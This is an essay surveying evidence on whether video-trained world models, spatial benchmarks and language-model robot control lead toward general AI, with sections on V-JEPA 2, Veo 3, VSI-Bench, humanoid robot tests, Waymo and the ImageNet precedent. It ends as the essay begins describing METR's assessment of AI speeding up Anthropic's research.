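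Training on more video helped only a little. The team used six tests to measure how well actions and objects could be classified from the encoder's summaries. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the average score by 1 point, and roughly tripling the size of the encoder raised it by another 1.5. With longer training and sharper video, the average reached 88.2 percent, 4 points above the starting score. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, so small gains on these tests don't mean that the encoder has little more to learn from video.

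A model trained only on video has not learned to predict the effects of its own actions. The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, along with records of how the arm and its gripper moved. The videos included failed attempts, and the training data did not indicate which attempts had succeeded.

To control a real robot arm, the researchers gave the system a photograph of the goal. The system predicted the summary of the scene after each of 800 possible movements and kept the movements whose predicted summaries were closest to the summary of the goal. It then repeated this with new movements similar to the best ones. After ten rounds, which took 16 seconds, the arm moved, and the system took a new picture and planned again.

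The team tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. For comparison they used Octo, a robot model trained by imitation on more than a million recordings of robots. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
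| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

The system succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test, so the figures for different tasks are not directly comparable. But it clearly outperformed Octo on most tasks after training on far less robot data, so it evidently learned something useful about handling objects from videos of people.

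Assran and colleagues also compared the two ways of learning from video. They adapted Cosmos, a generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to control the same arm. In one laboratory, Cosmos never succeeded in picking up the cup and placing it, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80 percent of attempts. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, even though it evaluated only 80 candidates at a time. Predicting summaries was therefore much more practical for planning, but the test does not show which model had learned more about the world, because Cosmos had fewer movements to choose from than V-JEPA 2.

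People did some of the planning for V-JEPA 2. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of the arm holding the object, the object near its destination, and the final result. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. As a sequence of movements gets longer, small prediction errors build up and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. In a separate test on kitchen videos, the model predicted what a person would do one second later, and its accuracy fell for predictions further ahead.

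V-JEPA 2 also cannot answer a question by itself. The team had to connect it to a language model and train the combination on 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. The combined system then set records for its size on several tests of video understanding, which shows that an encoder can learn to see without captions. But these tests provide no evidence that the encoder could reason about anything it doesn't see.

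### Solving problems by generating video

The best evidence that video models acquire general skills comes from Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). Wiedemer and colleagues gave tasks to Veo 3, which generates eight-second videos from a picture and a written instruction. They analysed 18,384 videos, judging the results by eye for 62 tasks and measuring performance on seven.

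Veo 3 could do many things it had not been trained to do. It outlined objects, sharpened blurred photographs, worked out which objects would fit into a backpack and showed a pair of hands rolling a burrito. It also solved some puzzles by animating the solution. Wiedemer and colleagues call this a "chain of frames", by analogy with the chain of thought that language models write out when they reason.

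In one of the measured tasks, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. On mazes of five by five squares, Veo 3 found a valid path in at least one of ten attempts 78 percent of the time. Veo 2, released only a few months earlier, managed 14 percent. Scoring the best of ten attempts is generous, since a model that succeeds on just one attempt in seven will succeed at least once in ten about 79 percent of the time:

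1 − (6/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79.

The results also don't come from video alone. A language model rewrites each instruction before Veo sees it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. But they found that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the main reasoning tasks from the picture by itself. When given the mazes as text, Gemini beat Veo 3 on small ones but did worse on nine-by-nine mazes, so drawing the path seems to help with larger spatial problems.

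A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 tasks in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting and medical images. Six video models made six videos for each task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4. The best model, OpenAI's Sora 2, averaged 1.72, and the version of Veo 3 that DeepMind had tested averaged 1.45. (OpenAI shut down Sora in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video*.)

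The models scored highest for keeping the picture steady and lowest for following instructions, where none averaged above 0.6. Kling, the weakest, scored 2.43 for steadiness and 0.01 for following instructions. Veo 3 could trace a short path but took wrong turns when there were many branches. In an object-handling task, it generated a new cucumber instead of using the one in the picture. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models mostly replay familiar patterns and favour plausible-looking results over correct ones.

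The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they score attempts differently. DeepMind's maze score counts the best of ten attempts, so it measures whether a model can ever solve a problem. Guo and colleagues averaged over every attempt, which measures how reliably it does so. Their grades are also rough, because they come from another AI model and cover only a few tasks in each category. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) improves on both points with 300 visual reasoning tasks and programs that check the answers against fixed rules.

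Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, followed up DeepMind's first study in November. They asked whether video models can learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without any further training, as language models can. One of their tests was a colour change that they had invented, so that no model could have practised it. For each dot in a picture,

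new red = 255 − blue,
new green = green,
new blue = (red + 128) mod 256.

A dot with red 200, green 50 and blue 30, for instance, becomes red 225, green 50 and blue 72.

When Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 was given this rule in words, it did no better than if it had left the picture unchanged. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 layouts tested, and using four examples reduced it further in 28. However, showing only the "after" picture helped almost as much as showing both the "before" and "after" pictures. Much of the improvement from the first example may therefore have come from seeing what the result should look like, not from working out the rule.

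Examples also helped a great deal with standard vision tasks, such as marking the joints of a moving person, but helped less with reasoning. On 50 tasks from VBVR-Pro, five examples reduced the error so slightly that the improvement could be due to chance. Too many examples sometimes made the results worse because the models mixed up elements from different examples.

Hochlehnert and colleagues see a parallel with the history of language models. OpenAI's GPT-1 needed extra training for each task, GPT-2 could attempt some tasks from an instruction, and GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt. They ask whether generative models develop the same way whatever data they are trained on. Both models in their study also handle text, so they don't know whether a model trained only on video would learn this way. If it would not, the ability that makes video models look general may come from language.

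### Why language models became general first

GPT-3 learned from examples in 2020, six years before researchers found the same ability in unmodified video models. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, offers an explanation for the delay. He suggests that language models may gain their abilities by copying the results of human thinking from text, without learning about the world as people do. Because a simple training method gives these models human-like abilities, one could instead infer that the human mind learns in a similar way, much as physicists accept Hooke's law of springs for its simplicity and accuracy.

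In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see only the shadows of things that pass behind them. A language model is similarly limited to the traces that human thought leaves in writing. For imitating thought, these traces may be more useful than video. A written proof sets out the steps of an argument, while an hour of video of the mathematician who found it might show only someone staring at a whiteboard, recording almost none of the reasoning despite containing far more data.

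Yang, Walker and colleagues had already partly replied in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024). They accept that language models have had much more practical effect, but argue that video contains important information about the physical world that is hard to put into words. They think video could become a common format for many tasks, as text has, with the model planning by generating a video of what to do. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* hypothesizes that this might work because video teaches a model to expect the kinds of structure and motion that occur in many problems.

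LeCun thinks video models have lagged because most of them try to predict every detail, not because of the data. Vincent Sitzmann, who builds world models at MIT, thinks the field is at an earlier stage. He expects embodied AI to have a breakthrough like that of language models, according to MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*. He ultimately wants a model that could be loaded onto an unfamiliar robot and work out how the robot's body and surroundings behave, but he calls this a "decades-out goal".

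These replies are convincing about physical skills, where V-JEPA 2's success with so little robot data supports them, but less convincing about general intelligence. Learning how cups and boxes move does not teach a model to prove a theorem or plan an experiment, and none of the replies explains how it would learn such things from ordinary footage. If Levine is right, many more hours of street and kitchen scenes would make models better at predicting motion but hardly any better at abstract reasoning. Recorded lectures and screen recordings of people at work should help more, because they capture some of those people's thinking.

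### Atlas

Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, has taken a different approach from both Meta and DeepMind. In *From Words to Worlds*, Li complains that most models chop images and video into a flat sequence of pieces, which makes simple tasks needlessly hard, such as counting the different chairs in a clip or recalling the layout of a room seen an hour earlier. *Atlas*, announced on 1 September 2026, is the company's attempt to solve this problem.

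Atlas accepts text, images, video and three-dimensional data. It gives each image a position in space to build what the company calls a "spatial context". A user can specify exactly where to place a virtual camera, and Atlas generates the view from there. It can produce 360-degree panoramas, explicit three-dimensional models and up to a minute of high-resolution video.

In one demonstration, World Labs gave Atlas a single ground-level photograph of a garden and asked for an aerial view. Atlas reproduced the garden correctly but invented everything around it. With a second photograph it also got the neighbouring cottage right, and with a third it got the main house right. World Labs says that two or three photographs are usually enough for a faithful reconstruction, and that Atlas outperforms the best models designed only for reconstruction.

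The company also reports that Atlas improves with more computing power in training, and expects this to continue. Language models have improved this way for years, so the claim bears on whether world models can too. But the company gives no figures and does not specify which abilities improve. Atlas could be producing more realistic pictures without getting any better at solving problems.

World Labs groups Atlas's abilities under four headings: generating views, reconstructing places, simulating space and time, and generating images. It does not list reasoning, though Atlas could turn out to reason well about space, since it has to keep track of where things are.

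Atlas also only partly meets Li's own requirements for a world model. It generates consistent scenes from many kinds of input, but the actions it handles best are camera movements, which change what is visible without changing the scene. A robot also needs to predict what will happen if it pushes a glass off the table. World Labs says that Atlas can help build simulations for training robots. In those simulations, separate software could calculate the effects of such actions.

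### Whether visual training improves other abilities

If learning from images and video leads to general intelligence, it should also improve performance on tasks that involve no pictures. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) comes close to testing this directly. The researchers trained one model on 520 billion pieces of text, and others on the same amount of text plus an equal amount of visual data. They measured how well each model predicted new text.

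Adding raw video made little difference, and on one collection of text the model with video did slightly better than the model without it. The model trained on images with captions did worst, and a mixture of video, captioned images and recordings of actions was slightly worse than text alone. The slight improvement with video is unimpressive, since that model had twice as much training overall, but it does show that a developer can add video without sacrificing language. The Decoder reports a more encouraging result for spatial skills from this research. The model learned to predict how a scene changes mostly from the general mixture of data, and only 1 percent of its data needed to be specific to the task.

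Visual training can harm a language model's reasoning if developers are careless. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) trained a small language model on raw video and then taught it to follow instructions about images. The video stage raised scores by an average of 2.9 points on video tests and 5.1 points on image tests. But the instruction stage lowered scores by 23.5 points on school mathematics problems and 15 points on a test of multi-step reasoning, though the model's general knowledge hardly suffered. The instructions all came with pictures, so the model probably lost skills that the training no longer exercised. Earlier projects reduced such losses by mixing in ordinary text.

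The clearest gain in reasoning comes from *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026). The researchers trained some models on images of pages from scientific documents and others on text extracted from the same pages. The models trained on images did better on science questions that contained no images. This was true even of models that had previously handled only language.

This is weaker support for learning through vision than it first seems, because the pictures were of documents, not of the physical world. The models were still learning from what people had written. Extracting text from a page can garble its equations and lose its diagrams, and the researchers think the page images helped because they preserved this information.

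The result fits Levine's explanation at least as well as LeCun's, since the useful images were records of human thought. To test which explanation is right, researchers could train one model on images of textbook pages and another on an equal amount of footage of streets and kitchens, then give both the same written problems. If LeCun is right, the everyday footage should also improve the answers, whereas on Levine's explanation most of the benefit would come from the textbooks.

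## How well AI systems judge space and act in it

If Levine is right that language models copy the results of human thinking, they should be better at reasoning than at judging distances or handling objects. Li described such a gap in *From Words to Worlds* in November 2025, writing that the best models "rarely perform better than chance" at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at showing an object from a new angle. She added that they can't get through mazes, recognise shortcuts or predict basic physics.

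Li's point about mazes was only partly true at the time, since Veo 3 could solve most small mazes within ten attempts. She cites no test for her point about distance, orientation and size, but it closely matches the questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark she helped create.

### Rooms on video

VSI-Bench tests whether a model can work out the layout of a room from a video. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) produced more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, factories and similar places. One question asks for the distance in metres between a keyboard and a television. The videos came with three-dimensional scans, so software could calculate most of the correct answers.

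An estimate earns a tenth of the marks for each of ten error limits it meets. The limits run from 50 percent of the true value down to 5 percent, in steps of 5 percentage points. Suppose the keyboard is 5 metres from the television and a model answers 4.1. Its error of 18 percent meets seven of the limits, so the answer scores 70 percent.

People averaged 79 percent on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points more than the best model of the time, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers defined chance as the score for always giving the most common answer to each kind of question, which was 34 percent. Seven of the 12 open models tested scored below that, but Gemini scored well above it. Li's statement therefore fairly described most open models in 2024, but not Gemini.

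It fit the leading models of 2025 even less well. GPT-5, released three months before her essay, averaged 55 percent. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) gives GPT-5's scores for each kind of question.

| Question | Commonest answer | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many objects of one kind are there? | 62.1 | 53.3 | 94.3 |
| How far apart are two objects, in metres? | 32.0 | 34.5 | 47.0 |
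| How big is an object? | 29.9 | 73.3 | 60.4 |
| How big is the room? | 33.1 | 47.5 | 45.9 |
| Which object is closest to another? | 25.1 | 63.7 | 94.7 |
| In which direction is an object? | 47.9 | 48.7 | 95.8 |
| Which turns lead to a place? | 28.4 | 50.3 | 95.8 |
| In what order did objects appear? | 25.2 | 68.9 | 100.0 |

Li was right about orientation, where GPT-5 did hardly better than guessing and people were almost always correct. She was half right about distance, because GPT-5 was poor at estimating distances in metres but often correctly identified the closest object. She was wrong about size, which GPT-5 judged better than people did.

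*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that GPT-5 has learned the typical sizes of objects, which may partly explain its success at estimating size. Anyone who knows how tall refrigerators usually are can estimate the height of one without looking at it. The paper also finds that GPT-5 still does worse than people at imagining a scene from another position.

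Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), three of whom had helped to create VSI-Bench, examined this weakness in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They found that the correct answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2", which explains how a model that always gives the most common answer can beat GPT-5 on them.

They then trained a small open model on 10,000 similar questions about other rooms. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 percent when it could see the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 percent when it could not, so training helped almost as much without the videos. The researchers then removed 2,768 of the 5,130 test questions, mostly ones with predictable answers. On the remaining questions, the trained model scored 48.7 percent with the videos and 32 percent without them, a wider gap than on the full set.

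This flaw matters most for models that have been trained on similar questions. Among models without such training, larger ones outscored smaller ones only when given the videos. A high score on the original test is still poor evidence of spatial ability unless the developer also reports the model's score without the videos.

Yang and colleagues also examined 163 of Gemini's wrong answers and attributed about 71 percent of them to faulty spatial reasoning. In one video, the camera panned right from a bed to a window. Gemini's answer was that a person would also have to turn right, but someone walking from the door to the bed would have to turn left. Its description of the room was correct, but it failed to separate the room's layout from the camera's movement. Prompting it to reason step by step in words did not improve its average score, but prompting it to draw a map of the room first helped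 with distances, which suggests that some of its difficulty was in using the visual information it already had.

### Puzzles for young children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests simpler visual skills with 388 questions of 22 kinds, drawing on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. In one kind, the viewer has to follow each of several crossing lines to its other end. In others, the viewer has to pick out the shadow that belongs to an object, or the one picture that differs from several similar ones.

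Adults averaged 94.1 percent. The best of the models tested in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 percent, about 15 points ahead of the next one. In a small pilot study, it scored roughly 20 percent behind six-year-olds. On the crossed lines, it scored 13.2 percent, against 89.5 for adults, and tended to switch to the wrong line at a crossing.

These results fit Li's general point better than her specific examples, because the same models do well on university-level questions that include pictures. Chen and colleagues think that models rely on their knowledge of language to compensate for poor sight. But the test is itself biased, since the models must answer in words, whereas a child can solve a line puzzle with a finger or a pencil. The researchers therefore also asked image and video generators to draw solutions to 280 of the puzzles. Drawing helped with following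 lines and spotting small differences, but the results were still unreliable.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with GPT-6 and Gemini 4. The newer models have been tested on a more demanding spatial task, controlling robots.

### Language models in control of robots

For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model made five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. The firm then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

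GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts at ten tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 of its attempts at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and walking the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages in the way. Every model succeeded in all its attempts at the walking task. Astra succeeded in 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

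Most of the failures involved handling everyday objects. In 90 attempts, the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. An abacus is easier to handle because the sum is trivial for a language model and each bead moves only along its rod. A shirt can crumple in countless ways, so the model has to decide again where to hold it after every movement. Moravec would expect this pattern, although the walking results fit his argument less well.

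Simulations leave out much of what makes handling objects difficult, because software can only approximate how a hand grips a plate or how cloth folds. Results from real machines are therefore a useful check. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra scored 79 out of 100, Sol 78 and Fable 75 on the firm's test with a real robot arm. The firm is adding harder tasks.

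XDOF, a company that builds equipment for robot research, uses a more difficult test. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes its 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, each of which a model attempts 30 times. The tasks include pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach and tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. The first version of GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested two months later, succeeded in 41.2 percent. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before in 143 valid attempts. These models can therefore sometimes handle cloth, although they all failed at laundry in the simulation.

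The pooled results show the same acceleration. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one index and tracks five of them back to January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in the index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

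Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. That forecast is based on three months of unusually fast progress, much of it from two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so a slower year would not be surprising. Robots controlled by language models are also still slow, and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

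A language model controlling a robot does more or less of the work depending on the software between it and the motors. Anthropic found in experiments that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly. They do much better when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot, and the models tested could not control a humanoid without one. In this setup, the model decides where to go and the controller keeps the robot upright.

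*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also notes that a language model controlling a robot takes time to think between commands and may be less reliable than conventional robot software. A delay of several seconds does no harm when a robot moves a chess piece, but it rules out catching a set of keys, one of Li's examples of everyday spatial intelligence.

### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

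Google DeepMind has taken a different approach from OpenAI by training a model specifically to control robots. Parada (2026) announced it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Such models take in camera images and instructions and output movements.

Its best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers with a 96 percent success rate. One Gemini model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

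The task is narrow. The robot has to recognise a bracket in a jumble, grasp it and place it in the order the line requires, but it does not fit the bracket to a car, and metal brackets do not crumple or spill. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google has not disclosed how many trials it ran, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. The public figure also does not specify whether a success means one bracket or a complete container. If it means one bracket, and errors are independent, a robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two times in three:

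0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66.

The robots also had training beyond general skills before they arrived at the factory. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes the head of Apptronik, which makes the Apollo 2, as saying that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only a little on the real line. That is good news for a factory that needs one job done, but it is weaker evidence of how the robot would cope with a job it had never practised.

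Its success rates elsewhere were lower and more varied. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three examples from laboratory tests. The new model closed a toolbox lid in 93 percent of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75 percent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent. But its predecessor had never managed the lid or the dustpan, and had moved the mug in only 29 percent of attempts.

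Robots that learn from demonstrations have also done more with vision than expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator says he thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more recorded demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot remotely and repeats the task hundreds of times. Vision can therefore substitute for touch in some robots, just as blind people use touch in place of vision. But these robots need hundreds of examples of each task, while a child can often copy an action after seeing it once or twice.

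### Driverless cars

Li also writes that AI without spatial intelligence "cannot effectively drive our cars". By that standard, some machines already have a good deal of spatial intelligence. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

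To drive as well as it does, a Waymo car has to estimate distances, predict how other road users will move, and act within a fraction of a second. Robots controlled by language models are too slow for that. Yet the car is not generally intelligent, and few people, if any, expect more driving to make it so. It cannot load a dishwasher or write a letter. Like the box jellyfish that lives among mangrove roots, it senses its surroundings well enough for a narrow set of tasks, but this has not led to broader abilities.

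Waymo's mistakes show the limits of spatial skill. On 11 November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. The car that tried to pass the patrol cars had presumably detected them, since it was steering around them. It seems to have missed what a human driver would understand at once, that police cars across a road mean stop, and if so, better vision would not have helped.

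This case counts against the idea that skilled perception and action naturally lead to general intelligence. It doesn't refute Li's view, because she considers spatial intelligence necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient.

### Larger general models or special ones

One view is that the gap between AI systems' language and spatial skills will close as general models improve. Li's view is that language models are badly suited to spatial tasks, and that closing the gap requires models built for three-dimensional worlds. V-JEPA 2 and Atlas are attempts at such models.

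In 2024 the evidence favoured Li's reading. Reasoning in words did not help models on VSI-Bench, and those trained on the most text still confused left and right. The results of late 2026 favour the other reading. In September, GPT-6 Astra surprised many people by making detailed three-dimensional models of objects such as a car transmission. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm, and by the fifth try it had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. Two months later, general models were ahead of specialised ones in Playground's rankings.

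But general ability does not explain everything. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rates how well models build interactive 3D scenes.

| Model | Intelligence Index | 3D scenes | Real robot arm | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest | 1271 | 75 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | 1318 | 79 | 71.0 |
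| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 1259 | 78 | 53.7 |

The humanoid scores are higher than the success rates because they include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in general ability, but Astra beats it on every spatial measure, which suggests that spatial skill doesn't simply follow general ability. Between Astra's first version and GPT-6.2, its Intelligence Index score rose by only 5 points, while its success rate on XDOF's robot doubled. Something in its training, such as more practice with three-dimensional models, probably improved its spatial skill in particular. Three models from two companies are too few to settle the matter.

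This gives Li some support, since it suggests that spatial skill needs its own kind of training. But developers can apparently provide that training within a general model, without the separate architecture she proposes. General models have also begun to do one of the jobs she intends for world models, producing simulated training data for robots. According to Gasgoo, Google already uses Gemini 4 Argon for this.

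The trend in scores therefore points towards the first reading, more clearly for planning and navigation than for manual skill. Dishes and laundry are a good test of that skill. If the next general models learn to load a washing machine with little special training, Li's case for a new kind of model will be much weaker. If they still can't, but a robot trained with a world model can, she will have been right about the part of spatial intelligence that matters most for robots.

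## Whether machine vision could start a rapid rise in machine abilities

If AI systems learn to see and act as well as people, three kinds of growth could follow. Companies could bring out many new kinds of AI products and robots, as Pratt forecast. AI systems could quickly get better at most of the mental tasks people do. Or AI could speed up AI research so much that each advance brings the next one sooner, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, since even a large rise in ability could come entirely from the work of human engineers.

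### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The best precedent for vision setting off rapid progress in AI is the ImageNet contest. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), large numbers of recruits labelled the images in the ImageNet collection by hand. The labels came from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from the general to the specific, so even this landmark of machine vision relied on language. The contest began in 2010 and used about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. A program made an error on a test image if none of its five guesses was right.

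| Year | Winner | Errors (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A program with hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
| | A trained person | About 5 |

Before AlexNet, engineers decided which edges and textures a program should look for, and the program learned only how to combine them. AlexNet, a deep neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned what to look for from the images themselves. This method mattered more than its winning score. Errors fell by 42 percent between 2010 and 2012, and by 59 percent over the next two years, when other teams had adopted neural networks.

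Programs improved less at finding objects than at naming them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, reports that naming errors fell to less than a quarter of their original level by 2014. When a program also had to mark where the object was, errors fell only from 42.5 to 25.3 percent. So the contest advanced spatial intelligence, which Li now cares about, less than its best-known results suggest.

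AlexNet succeeded because of its data, chips and algorithms, only some of which had to do with vision. Its main algorithms dated from the 1980s, when LeCun used similar networks to read handwritten digits. The chips were two video-game graphics cards, which are good at doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. In the 2015 passage quoted by Afflictor, Pratt similarly credits the progress of deep learning to large training datasets and cheap computing, and adds that the learning process had become simpler as the results improved.

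Vision did make its own contribution. The internet was full of photographs, and almost anyone can label one in a few seconds, so it was easy to collect examples with clear right answers. AlexNet also used convolution, a technique well suited to images. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so once it can detect an edge in one corner, it can detect that edge anywhere.

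Even so, neural networks had already improved speech recognition before the 2012 contest, so they would probably have become the dominant method without ImageNet, though perhaps some years later.

### From pictures to language

The next large advance came from translation. In 2014 Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained a neural network to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and then write a French sentence from that list. The method struggled with long sentences, because a single list had to represent the whole sentence. In 2017 other Google researchers introduced the transformer, which keeps a separate list of numbers for every word. At each layer, the network adjusts each word's numbers by mixing in information from the other words, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. For example, in "the bank of the river", "river" can change how the network represents "bank".

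The transformer had two advantages that mattered far beyond translation. In training, it can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits the same chips AlexNet used. It can also learn by predicting the next word, which requires no human labels because the text already contains the answer. Developers of language models could therefore use almost anything people had ever written, whereas ImageNet's builders had needed a person to look at every picture.

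Research on images still played a part. The transformer borrowed an important component from ResNet, the winner of the 2015 ImageNet contest. In ResNet, each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

output = x + F(x),

where x is the input and F(x) is the correction. If a layer has nothing useful to add, it can make the correction zero and pass its input on unchanged. This made it practical to train networks with a hundred layers or more. But the transformer does without convolution, the part of AlexNet best suited to images, and since 2020 many vision systems have used transformers themselves.

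The timing also counts against vision as the trigger of a rise in general ability. ResNet beat a trained person at labelling photographs in 2015 but could do nothing else. GPT-3, which could attempt many kinds of task from a few written examples, came out in 2020, after developers had switched to predicting text. To credit vision with the rise in general ability since then, one has to count the whole deep learning boom as an effect of ImageNet.

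### Robots that share what they learn

In Pratt's 2015 scheme, a robot uploads a record of what it perceived, what it did and how that turned out. Another robot in a similar situation can look up what worked instead of solving the problem from scratch. Robots could also gather experience by practising in simulation and learning from people. If a thousand robots work ten hours a day, each can draw on 10,000 new hours of experience daily. Better robots should sell better, which would put more of them to work and produce more experience.

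The hard part is recognising that two situations are alike. A robot that has learned to open one kitchen drawer gains little from the record if it can't tell that a drawer with a different handle is the same kind of thing. Pratt expected deep learning to solve this. He thought robots would soon match people at any associative memory task, which involves recalling the right response to a complicated input such as a camera image. Vision mattered to his forecast mainly because it let robots compare situations in this way.

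Hsu reports in *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* that Pratt called the robotics revolution "pending" but gave no date. Pratt was concerned enough about lost jobs to suggest that everyone might own a robot and live on what it earned.

So far, the number of robots has grown steadily. According to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9 percent in 2025 to a record 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. If Pratt's loop were driving these sales, growth should be speeding up. But doubling in seven years requires average growth of over 10 percent a year, so growth in 2025 was slightly below the recent average. The federation expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year.

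Growth also varies widely by country. Robot installations rose by 20 percent in China in 2025 but fell by 19 percent in Japan, and German sales fell by 8 percent. The shared experience that Pratt describes should help robots everywhere, so local investment probably explains more of the growth.

Robots that work outside factories, in jobs such as transport and cleaning, are a better test of Pratt's forecast than factory robots, many of which repeat a programmed movement and learn nothing. The IFR's *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent* reports that sales of these service robots to businesses grew by 24 percent. The federation also says that AI, machine vision and other sensors are making robots more capable, while easier programming opens up new uses. This is the kind of diversification Pratt had in mind, but it is happening at the pace of an ordinary growing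 industry.

The faster progress in robot control since September 2026 came largely from general language models, not from fleets pooling their experience. Pratt remains cautious. The Toyota Research Institute's notice *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up* summarises a recent interview in which he says that humanoid robots are advancing as their AI improves, but that reasoning, a shortage of data and cycles of hype remain obstacles.

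### AI that speeds up AI research

Researchers have begun to measure the kind of feedback Good described. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and reviewed internal data, without payment.

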